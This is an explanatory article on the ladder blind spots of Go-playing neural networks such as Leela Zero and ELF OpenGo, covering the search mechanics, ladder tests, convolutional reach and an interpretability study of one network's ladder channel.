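# Blind spots of Go value networks in ladders, capturing races and perturbed positions

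## What does a Go value network estimate, and what counts as a blind spot?

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one (Plaat, 2020). In October 2017, DeepMind announced a stronger successor, AlphaGo Zero (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), and the leading open-source Go programs have since copied its design. In this design, a neural network estimates who is winning, and a search uses those estimates to look ahead.

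These programs are far stronger on average than any human, but they misjudge some positions that a club player or even a beginner reads correctly. The best-documented cases are ladders (forced chases across the board), capturing races (fights in which each side tries to capture the other first), and positions with one or two added stones that should make no difference.

### The rules that matter here

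Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes its stones off the board.

A single black stone in the open middle of the board has four liberties, the points above, below, left and right of it. If White plays on three of them, the stone is in atari, meaning it has one liberty left and White threatens to capture it on the next move. Black can reply by playing on that last liberty. This forms a group of two stones with three liberties, which is out of immediate danger.

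A group can also survive without running if it has two separate eyes, where an eye is a single empty point that the group walls in. If a black group has only one eye and White has filled every outside liberty, White can play inside the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two eyes, a white stone played in one has no liberty of its own and captures nothing, because Black still has the other eye. White can therefore never fill both, and the group is permanently safe. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the result usually depends on how many liberties each has, because each side can fill only about one per turn.

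The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules that Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe in *ELF OpenGo*, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. The half point rules out ties, so with perfect play every position is a win or a loss, apart from rare endless repetitions under some rules.

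### One network with two outputs

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues set out the design in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network takes a board position *s* and produces two things at once:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable weights. The policy output *p* gives every legal move, including a pass, a probability, which the search uses as that move's prior. The value output *v* is a number between −1 and +1, where +1 means a certain win for the player to move and 0 means an even game. Researchers often call these the "policy network" and the "value network", although in this design they share almost all their layers. Those layers are convolutional, which means each one computes its numbers for a board point from the three-by-three patch around that point in the previous layer.

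All the training data come from games that the program plays against itself. Training starts from random weights. For every move of every game the program runs a search, and the share of the search that each move received becomes a set of probabilities, *π*, usually much better than the network's raw *p*. At the end the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1. Each stored example holds a position, the search probabilities there, and the eventual winner. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

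$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy towards the search's choices, and the last keeps the weights small. The retrained network plays 400 test games against the current best one, and if it wins more than 55%, it replaces that network in generating new games. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games this way in its three-day run.

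The value output estimates who wins if two copies of the current program play on from the given position, which can differ from who wins with best play. For most positions the difference hardly matters, since the copies play very well. But if both copies misread a fight, the recorded winner may be wrong, and the network then learns from that label. If a kind of position almost never comes up in self-play, the network has hardly any labels for it.

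The value output also gets less information from each game than the policy does. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) notes that a game yields only one noisy win-or-loss result, while the policy gets a target at every searched move. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show which corner it was. Wu's program, KataGo, therefore also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. In a shorter test run without these extra targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

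### Four programs

AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games of a match against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Its input was 17 grids of zeros and ones: eight for the player's stones now and over the previous seven turns, eight for the opponent's, and one for the colour to move. Nobody programmed in what a liberty or an eye is. DeepMind never released the trained network, so outsiders have mostly studied replications of it.

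Gian-Carlo Pascutto published Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, and volunteers supplied the computing power to train it. Its documentation calls it a "fairly faithful reimplementation" with 18 input grids instead of 17. The extra grid corrects a small asymmetry in the original, which made the edge of the board easier to detect when Black was to move.

Facebook's AI research group developed ELF OpenGo. An early version, trained in April 2018, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Tian and colleagues released the code and a stronger network in 2019. Wu could run ELF's network inside Leela Zero's software, which implies that the ELF and Leela Zero networks took the same kind of input: stones, recent history and the player to move.

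KataGo, which Wu first described in 2019, is the one still in active development. Unlike the others, its network receives some facts about the board that ordinary code computes, including liberty counts and ladders, along with the stones. It also took much less computation to train, passing ELF's strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF had used 2,000 for about two weeks. A public training run began in November 2020, and volunteers have since contributed more than 106 million games. In late August 2026, KataGo began to switch its self-play to transformers, a network design in which each point can use information from every other point within one layer. Its strongest rated network is now a transformer. Studies of KataGo from before that summer concern its convolutional networks.

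### One simulation of the search

These programs all use search to choose a move instead of just playing the one with the highest prior. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, always playing the highest-prior move, and measured an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the same program with search. On that scale, a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about three games in four.

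The search builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. One simulation goes like this:

1. It starts at the current position and picks the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT. It does the same in the position that follows, and so on down the tree, until it picks a move that no earlier simulation has tried there.
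2. The program adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once, which yields priors for the next moves and one value.
3. The program goes back up the path to the start. It adds one to the count of every move along the way and works the new value into each move's average, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other.

After the last simulation, the program in a competitive game normally plays the move that received the most simulations. Earlier programs, including the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, also played fast games to the end from positions in the tree to get a second estimate of the value. AlphaGo Zero dropped these fast games, so the network's value is the only estimate added to the tree unless a simulation reaches the end of the game.

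For KataGo, Wu gives the PUCT score of a candidate move *c* as

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

*V(c)* is the average value of all positions searched below the move, *P(c)* is the move's prior, and *N(c)* is the number of simulations the move has received. The sum runs over all candidate moves, and the constant c_PUCT is 1.1 in KataGo and 1.5 in ELF. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few simulations so far.

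Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position and only two moves matter.

| Move | Average value V | Prior P | Simulations N | Bonus | PUCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 80 | 1.1 × 0.60 × 10 / 81 = 0.081 | 0.281 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 20 | 1.1 × 0.30 × 10 / 21 = 0.157 | 0.307 |

The next simulation goes to B, although A has the better average. Suppose it reaches a strong reply for the opponent, and the network values the new position at −0.30 from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B. B's average drops from 0.15 to (20 × 0.15 − 0.30) / 21, or about 0.129. B's PUCT score is now 0.279, below A's 0.282, so the following simulation goes to A.

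B's average drops only slightly, which is typical of this method. In minimax, the classic chess search, a move's value is its value after the opponent's best reply, so one sound refutation is enough to reject it. Here a move's value is an average over everything searched below it, so a refutation has little effect until the search has run many simulations through it, and each of those simulations relies on the network's evaluation.

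The prior matters just as much. A move with no simulations has no average, so KataGo uses the value of the current position minus a small penalty. If B had a prior of 0.01 and A's average stayed at 0.20, the search would first try B after roughly 300 simulations.

### What counts as a blind spot

A value network's estimates are inexact in nearly every position. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes the opening book he built for the 9×9 board with a specially trained network. The book gives many side lines a winning chance of around 70%, although the true figure can only be 0 or 100%. These are ordinary errors because they follow no pattern that anyone could name in advance, and a human who disagreed with one of them would more likely be wrong than right.

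A blind spot is a class of positions that a person can describe and recognise, on which the program is badly wrong, for example predicting a win in a lost game, and where a much weaker player can see the right answer. The best-known example is ring groups, which are connected groups whose stones form a closed loop. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that KataGo systematically misjudges large ones, as do Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program Fine Art. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat KataGo in 2022. Large rings are rare in human games, but an opponent who knows what to aim for can produce one reliably. Because the class is recognisable, an opponent can set out to exploit it, whereas scattered errors only lose the program an occasional game.

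Some earlier work used "blind spot" more loosely. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) mentions researchers who searched collections of brilliant tactical moves and found positions where the best move had a prior of almost zero. The paper distinguishes these from its own examples, where ordinary players do better than the program, because most humans would also miss the brilliant moves. Outside Go, *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the term for mistakes caused by an incomplete representation, where the learning system's input leaves out something it needs. That explanation does not fit here, because the input includes every stone on the board and a person looking at the same stones can work out the answer.

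The condition about weaker players excludes some large failures. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, contains a string of more than a dozen stones in atari that it would be a mistake for the opponent to capture yet. Wu told Go Magic that a network trained only on normal play is "basically hopeless" there. He trained a network on that single position for a week, and about halfway through it began to find moves that he had not seen in other analyses. The problem is a hard position more than a blind spot, because professionals and amateurs have been revising their own solutions for generations, even though the shape is easy to recognise and the normally trained network's mistake is large.

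## How badly did AlphaGo Zero and its replications misread ladders?

In a ladder, the attacker puts a fleeing group in atari, the defender extends it to gain a second liberty, and the attacker puts it in atari again. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that ladders are often the first tactic a beginner learns. Following one takes more patience than skill, because neither player has much choice until the chase reaches the edge of the board or a stone in its path.

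### One ladder, move by move

On a Go board, columns run from A to T, skipping I, and rows from 1 at the bottom to 19 at the top. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela tested Leela Zero on a position with a black stone at F4 and white stones next to it at E4 and F3. The black stone has two liberties, F5 and G4, and White starts the ladder by playing G4.

| White plays | Black has to run to | Black's liberties then |
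| --- | --- | --- |
| G4 | F5 | F6, G5 |
| F6 | G5 | G6, H5 |
| H5 | G6 | G7, H6 |
| G7 | H6 | H7, J6 |
| J6 | H7 | H8, J7 |

After these ten moves the corner looks like this, with X for Black and O for White:

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  O  X  .  .
6  .  .  .  .  .  O  X  X  O  .
5  .  .  X  O  O  X  X  O  .  .
4  .  .  X  X  O  X  O  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  O  X  O  .  .  .  .
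2  .  .  .  X  X  O  .  .  .  .
   A  B  C  D  E  F  G  H  J  K
```

If Black plays elsewhere, White captures the group. White must also keep giving atari, and from the correct side. If White had answered Black's F5 at G5 instead of F6, Black would have run to F6 and had three liberties, enough to escape.

Every four moves the same shape reappears one column to the right and one row higher. A ladder that crosses the whole board takes about 60 moves, by xela's estimate. This one is shorter because White already has stones in the upper right, at P17 and R16. On move 43 White plays Q16, which leaves 22 black stones with a single liberty at R15. If Black extends to R15, the group's only liberty is S15, so White captures the whole group.

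In xela's second position the lower left is the same, but Black has stones at Q16 and R17 in the upper right. The first 41 moves can go as before. On move 42 Black reaches Q15 and connects to the stone at Q16, which gives the group four liberties, so White can no longer capture it. The stone at Q16 is the ladder breaker, ten columns and twelve rows from where the chase began.

Humans don't necessarily read all those moves. In the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, which MikeKyle started in August 2018, John Fairbairn says people mostly apply a "rule of six". The ladder takes up four points in each row, and a stone on any of those, or on the point just beyond either end, can change the result. A player therefore looks along a diagonal band six points wide and checks which colour comes first. Reading the moves out one by one also works, and another poster, a 4-dan amateur (dan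 ranks begin at about the level of a strong club player), replied that he had never used the rule.

### Chasing in a ladder that fails, running in one that works

Either side can misplay a ladder. The attacker does so by chasing when the ladder fails. In the second position, White has added 21 stones by move 41, and no two of them are connected. Once Black is out of danger, a black stone at F7 puts the white stones at F6 and G7 in atari at the same time, and White can save only one. Black has similar double threats all along the ladder's path.

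The fleeing side can misread a ladder by running when the ladder works. In the first position, the F4 stone is lost as soon as White plays G4, and Black should play elsewhere. If Black runs all the way to Q15, Black loses 22 stones instead of one.

In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), another forum thread, a poster called kwhyte argues that running from a ladder that works is a much worse mistake than chasing in one that doesn't. The post gives no calculation, and the comparison depends on when the player notices, since running for one or two moves loses little but running to the end usually loses the game. Because of this difference, kwhyte predicts that a network will first learn to treat every unclear ladder as working. Leela Zero roughly followed this prediction, although ELF OpenGo may not have.

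### AlphaGo Zero and the early Leela Zero

The first sign that AlphaGo Zero had difficulty with ladders came from the paper that introduced it. Silver and colleagues list the Go concepts that the program discovered for itself, including life and death and capturing races, and say that, surprisingly, it understood ladders only "much later in training". A sample game from hour 19 of the three-day run already shows the fundamentals of life and death, but the paper gives no hour, test or error rate for ladders. The original AlphaGo had received information about ladders as part of its input, and DeepMind had removed it to see whether a program could do without human help.

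Leela Zero copied that choice, and its users could see the effects. In early January 2018 its network was still very small, with five blocks of two convolutional layers each. An earlier version had already reached 4-dan on the Fox Go server after more than 200 games against humans. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, one poster offered a game between two of its networks as evidence that Leela Zero now understood ladder breakers, because one side had placed a stone in a ladder's path. A European 5-dan replied that the stone did not break the ladder, which was only about eight points long. Uberdude, a British 4-dan, suggested that the networks had learned what a ladder breaker usually looks like, a stone touching the diagonal path, but could not tell whether it worked.

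On 9 January Uberdude reported that Leela Zero had got into trouble with a ladder against a human on the Online Go Server. Another poster was surprised that self-play hadn't taught it to avoid ladders it couldn't judge. Bill Spight replied that two players with the same blindness have difficulty teaching each other, so Leela Zero might never play such ladders out.

Ten months later, the networks were far stronger but still misread ladders. Uberdude (2018), in *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*, describes games in which he entered Leela Zero's moves against strong players on the Fox server. In one game, against a 7-dan, the program gave atari to start a ladder that failed, even after 15,000 simulations. When the opponent extended, it abandoned the ladder and accepted a poor local result, but it was winning again about a dozen moves later. In another game, it made the same kind of mistake, partly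 recovered, and lost after Uberdude also misclicked. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted the ladders that Leela Zero read correctly.

xela's test was more orderly. It put seven Leela Zero networks, from different stages of the project, through four situations: the working and the failing ladder, each from the attacker's and the runner's side. Every search had 2,000 simulations. The earliest, network 45, failed both versions of the working ladder, partly because it kept giving atari from the wrong side. By then it had 1.5 million self-play games behind it and could challenge dan-level amateurs.

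The failing ladder, with White to move, gave a stranger result. Here G4 is a mistake.

| Network | Blocks | Prior of G4 | Simulations on G4 | Move chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (mistake) |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (mistake) |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (mistake) |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 | H3 |

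Only the three middle networks started the bad ladder, although they were much stronger players than the first three. Network 116's search gave Black's escape only 34 simulations. It stopped partway up the board, where the value output still gave White a 79% chance of winning. The weaker networks' searches followed the ladder for longer and found that it failed.

Value estimates could also be wrong very close to the end of a ladder. In the working ladder, network 91 followed the chase until White was one move from capturing 22 stones, and at that point it gave Black a 69% chance of winning. Four simulations lowered this to 17%. After the capture, the network's estimate for White was 100%.

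Network 258 seemed to evaluate both ladders without reading them out, and xela wondered whether a bigger network had solved the problem. One pair of positions couldn't settle that, and Uberdude suggested moving the ladder breaker sideways one point at a time to see whether the network's evaluation changed when the breaker stopped working.

Dave Sigaty, a 6-dan, soon found a failure in a later network, number 266. He took the working ladder, let White start it with G4, and had Black reply at P15, which breaks it. Network 266's preferred reply for White was nearby at Q14, which doesn't repair the ladder. In 1.3 million simulations, the search tried Black's escape at F5 only three times. When he played F5 himself, White's estimated chances fell within 2,000 simulations. According to a comment in the *Leela Zero progress thread* on another forum, ladders also still sometimes ruined games for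 the 40-block networks.

Uberdude also recalled that around the time of network 157, Leela Zero tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as failing. If he was right, Leela Zero should have tended to chase stones in ladders that failed, and ELF to run in ladders that worked. His games on Fox and the table above fit the prediction for Leela Zero, but the evidence on ELF is more mixed.

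### The ELF OpenGo ladder test

Tian and colleagues at Facebook had reason to study ladders closely because they were retraining ELF OpenGo from scratch and keeping the intermediate networks. They collected 100 games containing ladders from the Computer Go Server, where they had entered their prototype to play other programs. They took the one position that decided the ladder from each game and included it in all eight rotations and reflections, for a total of 800 boards.

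They ran networks from throughout training on these boards, at 1,600 and at 6,400 simulations per move, and counted how often the program chose a move that left it vulnerable to the ladder. The test therefore scores the move chosen after a search, so a network whose value output was wrong could still pass if the search corrected the error.

Training ran for 1.5 million minibatches of 2,048 positions each. The learning rate, which sets how far each minibatch shifts the network's weights, dropped to a tenth of its value after 500,000 minibatches and again after a million. In general, ladder play improved while the learning rate stayed constant, got worse after a cut, and then recovered. Tian and colleagues plot the mistake rates and describe the curves, but give no percentages. The higher simulation count generally reduced the mistakes but never eliminated them, because the search still relies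 on the same network to select which moves to examine and to estimate who is ahead.

The program was still making ladder mistakes late in training, when it was stronger than the prototype that had beaten professionals. The retrained network matched the prototype after about a million minibatches and was winning 60% of games against it by the end. Tian and colleagues conclude that the network never fully mastered ladders and suspect that it memorised particular cases. Facebook (2019) also guesses that it needed extra training for each extra length of ladder.

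Every position comes from a game where a ladder had become decisive, and Tian and colleagues call the collection "difficult". The mistake rate therefore applies to hard ladders that mattered, and it is probably well above the rate on all ladders that come up in play, most of which are short or obvious. It is an even weaker guide to how often ELF would lose a game because of a ladder. Rotating and reflecting the positions doesn't add new ladders, so the sample has only 100 distinct positions, and a true rate of 30%, for example, could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from 21% to 39%. The rise and fall during training is more reliable, because every network faced the same positions.

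*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a much larger ladder experiment on two ten-block networks, one of them purely convolutional, trained on a million games between strong human players. The researchers froze each network and trained a small extra output on top of it to predict whether the fleeing group would escape. This tested whether the frozen network already computed anything useful about the ladder. The test set held 166,500 ladders from human games, taken from a collection with equal numbers of escapes and captures.

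The convolutional network got 59.15% of them right. The other network, in which three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks, got 80.01%. The scoring counted every unsure answer as wrong, so the 59% can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Both networks had also learned from human games instead of self-play, and they used no search. Still, the result suggests that a convolutional network had trouble with ladders even when the cases weren't selected for difficulty, as ELF's were.

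### Twenty wins against professionals

ELF's prototype won all 20 of its games against professionals, playing five each against Kim Jiseok (ranked third in the world at the time), Shin Jinseo (fifth), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th). It had won the first 14 when Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced it on 2 May in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*.

The humans had unlimited time, and a game typically lasted three to four hours. ELF ran on a single graphics processor and took about 50 seconds per move. PyTorch's *Releases* page lists the settings for the first 14 games, in all of which the professional resigned. A weaker early version played the first two with 20,000 simulations per move, and the prototype played the rest with 80,000, which is 50 times the lower setting in the ladder test. The match and the ladder test therefore used rather different amounts of search, as well as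 different networks.

The ladder problem seems to have appeared even at 80,000 simulations. Tian and colleagues plot ELF's estimate of its chances of winning through eight of the games. In places the estimate drops suddenly, which means the program had misjudged what was coming. They attribute the drops to "various weaknesses" and give ladders as their example. The professionals gained an advantage at these moments but failed to keep it.

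In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, Uberdude reports that a fine-tuned update of the prototype, run inside Leela Zero's software, favored running out of a working ladder in the fourth published professional game. His rule of thumb predicts this mistake for ELF. The retrained network briefly ranked the move first but rejected it after a few thousand simulations. However, Facebook's 2019 example of the problem shows the opposite mistake, with Black chasing White in a ladder from which White escapes.

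The ELF prototype also played 998 games against another program, Leela Zero, in May 2018 and won 980. In *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, Uberdude attributes one of the 18 losses to ELF misreading a ladder.

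## Why is a ladder hard for a convolutional network to judge?

To judge a ladder without playing it out, a network has to connect the stones where the chase starts with a stone that may be on the far side of the board. Each convolutional layer combines information only within small patches, so a network with too few layers can't connect distant stones. This limited the smallest Leela Zero networks, but larger ones could connect stones across the whole board and still misjudged ladders.

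### How far information travels

After one 3×3 convolutional layer, the numbers at a board point can depend on stones up to one point away. After two layers they can depend on stones up to two points away, because the numbers at each neighbouring point already depend on that point's own neighbours. A diagonal step counts the same as a straight one, since the 3×3 patch includes its corners.

AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero arrange these layers in residual blocks. Each block has two convolutional layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, so the block only has to compute a change to its input. One more convolutional layer comes before the first block. A network with 20 blocks therefore has 1 + 2 × 20 = 41 layers, and information can travel 41 points. The farthest it needs to travel on a 19×19 board is 18 points, from one corner to the opposite one. It can do so by the end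 of the ninth block, which leaves 11 blocks to process it.

The positions that xela tested show that this reach can be of little use. In the failing ladder, the breaker at Q16 is twelve rows above White's first move at G4, so its influence needs twelve layers to reach G4. The working ladder has white stones in that corner instead. A network that detected the difference should give G4 a high prior in the working ladder and a low one in the failing ladder.

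| Network | Blocks | Reach in points | Prior of G4, ladder works | Prior of G4, ladder fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 5 | 11 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 11 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 13 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 21 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 31 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 41 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 81 | 97% | 3% |

Up to network 173, the prior was almost the same whether the ladder worked or not. Distance can explain this for the five-block networks, whose reach falls one point short. The policy output does end with a layer that connects every point to every other, but in the 40-block network that Haoxing Du (2023) studied in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, this layer does little more than copy its input. The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks reach far enough, so their failure must have another cause. xela guesses that the first five or ten blocks deal with basic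 shapes and only the later ones take in larger areas, in which case the useful reach would be much shorter than the layer count implies. The table compares only two positions, which also differ in who holds the other corners, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Finding the first stone on a diagonal

The result of a ladder depends on which stone the chase meets first. The network therefore has to pass over any number of empty points along a diagonal and stop at the first stone. A single layer can do one step of this. Let *B* be 1 at every point with a black stone and *S* be 1 at every point with a stone of either colour, with both 0 elsewhere. For the diagonal that runs up and to the right, the step is

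$$t_{k+1}(x,y) = \max\bigl(0,\; B(x{+}1,y{+}1) + t_k(x{+}1,y{+}1) - S(x,y)\bigr)$$

starting from *t* = 0 everywhere. At an empty point, *t* becomes 1 if the next point along the diagonal has a black stone, or if the next point is empty and its own *t* is already 1. At an occupied point *t* stays at 0, so a signal from farther along can't get past. After *k* layers, *t* marks every empty point whose first stone in that direction is black and no more than *k* points away.

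The formula uses only addition, subtraction and a cut-off at zero, which these networks perform in every layer. It also needs the positions of the stones at every step, and Du found channels in Leela Zero that keep the positions of each player's stones throughout the network. The design therefore allows the scan, and the difficulty is in learning it.

Each layer has its own weights. If training has produced this step in the first eight layers, the network can follow a diagonal for eight points. To follow it for nine, another layer has to learn the same step separately, from games in which a stone nine points away changed the outcome. A person who understands the rule for eight points can apply it to nine without seeing another example. If a layer in the middle lacks the step, the signal stops there and later layers cannot carry it further.

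The network also has to check more than one diagonal. A ladder can run in four directions, and each needs its own scan because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every point on the board but doesn't rotate them. Within one direction, stones on six neighbouring diagonals can matter, and the network has to compare them to determine which comes first. In MikeKyle's thread on ladder blindness, a 2-dan poster described a rule for this that compares the closest white stone on one diagonal with the closest black stone on the next. The poster thought this was probably near the limit of what gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights during training, could find even with a lot of training.

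Even a perfect scan would get some ladders wrong, because the colour of the first stone in the path doesn't always determine whether the ladder works. A white stone in the path would normally help White, but suppose it has only two liberties. If Black's next extension takes one of them, the stone is in atari. This is a counter-atari: if White continues the chase, Black can capture the stone and gain liberties. A black stone may also fail to break a ladder if it is short of liberties. In the same thread, John Fairbairn argued that such complicated cases are uncommon, and that a program handling only simple ladders would still be better off than the programs of 2018.

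### The inductive-bias explanation

A network's inductive bias is the set of assumptions built into its design, which make some patterns easier to learn than others. In a convolutional network, these assumptions are that nearby points matter most to each other and that a local pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. They suit most of Go, where the safety of a group usually depends on the stones around it. But the outcome of a ladder may depend on a stone a dozen empty points away.

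Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks "lack the right inductive bias to handle ladders" and memorise specific situations instead. Facebook's announcement of the same research goes a little further, calling it "likely" that the program learns ladders by brute force, needing more training for each extra length, instead of finding a pattern that carries over to ladders it hasn't seen. One possible cause is that the network must learn the scan separately in each layer, although neither text gives a mechanism.

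Both texts present this as conjecture. The ELF team measured only mistake rates, which show that over about 20 million self-play games the program learned ladders far less efficiently than people do. The team does not report how the rates vary with ladder length, whether they differ between familiar and unfamiliar ladders, or what the network computes. A shortage of useful training examples could have produced the same mistake rates.

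Some other evidence supports the design half of the explanation. In the larger test on ladders from human games, a network with some attention layers did much better than a purely convolutional one trained on the same games. The 2-dan poster in MikeKyle's thread also says that a few people had successfully hard-coded just the diagonal scans, without telling the network whether the ladder worked. If that is right, the scan was a large part of what the networks lacked, but the post gives no details or figures.

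Neither of these tells us whether a network without such help memorises. For that, somebody had to look inside one.

### Inside a 40-block Leela Zero network

Du did this during an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Leela Zero network had 40 blocks and 47 million weights. Du chose it over KataGo because KataGo receives ladder information as input, which would have left little to discover. The study used no search and looked only at the policy output, so its findings concern the prior of a ladder move, not the estimated chance of winning.

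The test used 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair had the same ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but one also had a ladder breaker. The positions of the ladder and breaker varied from pair to pair. The move that continued the ladder had an average prior of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (Du averaged the logarithms of the priors). So the network could distinguish ladders that worked from ladders that didn't on these boards.

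To find out where this judgement came from, Du used activation patching. The network's internal numbers for a given board are called its activations. Du ran the network on the board without the breaker, but replaced some of the activations with those from the same place in the run on the board with the breaker. If the prior of the ladder move then fell, the replaced numbers had carried information about the breaker. Du expressed the size of the effect as

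$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

An effect of 0% means the replacement made no difference, and 100% means the network responded as though the breaker were on the board.

Path patching is a more selective version of ordinary patching. The shortcuts in a residual network let information skip blocks, so it can take many routes from input to output. Three blocks give eight routes, since each block can either process the information or be skipped. Ordinary patching changes every route through the chosen place, while path patching changes only one, such as the route from an early block straight to the output. This separates the block's own contribution from what later blocks do with its results.

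Path patching showed that blocks before about the tenth had almost no direct effect on the output. Their indirect effect was large, however, especially that of the first five, which seemed to produce something that later blocks used.

Most of the effect came from one channel. Each block in this network outputs 256 numbers for each board point, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole 19×19 board. Du patched channel 118 in the first five blocks, which replaced 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks output for one position. This had an effect of 79.9%. Applied to the average figures, that would reduce the prior of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%.

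The network also formed its judgement very early. Information moves two points per block, and in Du's example the breaker was too far away to affect the ladder move until at least four blocks had processed the board. By the fifth block, channel 118 already differed drastically between the two boards. Du had wondered whether the network searches internally in some way. Some channels did look as if they were playing out the ladder, but they had no effect on the prior. Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics.

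The 79.9% figure is not channel 118's share of the relevant computation, because some parts of a network can push the result the other way and the positive effects could then add up to more than 100%, as a reader of the study pointed out. Du did find late blocks that worked against the judgement. Du also identified 154 combinations of block and channel, spread over the first four blocks, that help to form channel 118, but together these accounted for only about 40% of its effect. How the network detects a breaker remains mostly unexplained.

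### Is this memorisation?

Leela Zero relies mostly on one channel, 118, for ladders and breakers in many different places, which would be surprising if it had memorised ladder positions. The channel isn't specific to ladders. When Du moved one of the black stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy output changed completely, but the channel looked nearly the same. It appears to hold a general signal about distant stones, which later blocks combine with a separate recognition that a ladder has started. This is closer to the diagonal scan than to a store of memorised positions.

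Other findings fit the ELF team's account better. The network has separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run. Du studied one direction in detail, and work by Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman suggests that each of the others has a similar early channel. The network therefore had to learn each direction separately, whereas a person who learns to read a ladder in one direction can read it in all four.

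The network's accuracy also depends on the ladder's starting length, meaning how much of it is already on the board. According to a footnote, all the test ladders had one of two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ones much worse. The 39.7% and 3.4% therefore describe ladders that Leela Zero handles well, and don't represent its performance on ladders in general.

I would put the evidence together like this: the network generalises across the board but poorly across lengths.

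That counts against the idea that Leela Zero memorised whole positions, and is consistent with Facebook's suggestion that each length needs its own training. The match is loose because Facebook was presumably thinking of the whole length of the chase, and its network had half as many blocks as the one Du examined.

### When both players share the same blindness

Du attributes the poor results on long ladders to the training data, where long ladders are very rare because players almost never play ladders out in real games. Self-play can make this shortage worse, because both players have the same misconceptions.

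Suppose that both copies of a program wrongly evaluate a failing ladder as working. White starts it, Black gives up the stone and plays elsewhere, and White eventually captures it. Nothing in the game record shows that Black could have escaped, and the result seems to confirm that White's move was good. If both copies instead evaluate a working ladder as failing, White never starts it, so the ladder never appears in the game record.

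Leela Zero's network 116 shows the first pattern. After White's mistaken G4 in xela's failing ladder, the network gave Black's escape a prior of only 6%, compared with 40% and 31% for invasions of two other corners. In a self-play game, Black would probably have invaded a corner and left White's mistake unpunished.

Bill Spight described this mutual blindness in *Leela Zero Stuck*. He added that it isn't specific to AI, since two humans who share a blind spot have the same difficulty.

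One objection is that a program should learn from mistakes that cost it games. In the same thread, moha pointed out that a player who is behind has a reason to play out an unclear ladder, because it makes the result more random. MikeKyle similarly suggested that if a ladder is a coin toss to the program, it should seek ladders when losing and avoid them when winning. Either way, some ladders would be played to the end, and the results would correct the network.

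In reply, kwhyte accepted that the first few steps of a ladder would come up fairly often, since a network soon learns to consider every atari. But to complete a long ladder, both players must choose the right move dozens of times in a row. If they chose each move correctly 90% of the time, they would complete a 40-move ladder in about 1.5% of attempts, and at 80%, about once in 7,500. Unfinished ladders could also mislead the network, because a player who abandons one partway usually ends up badly off. The network might then learn never to stop a ladder once it has started, before it learns which ladders to start.

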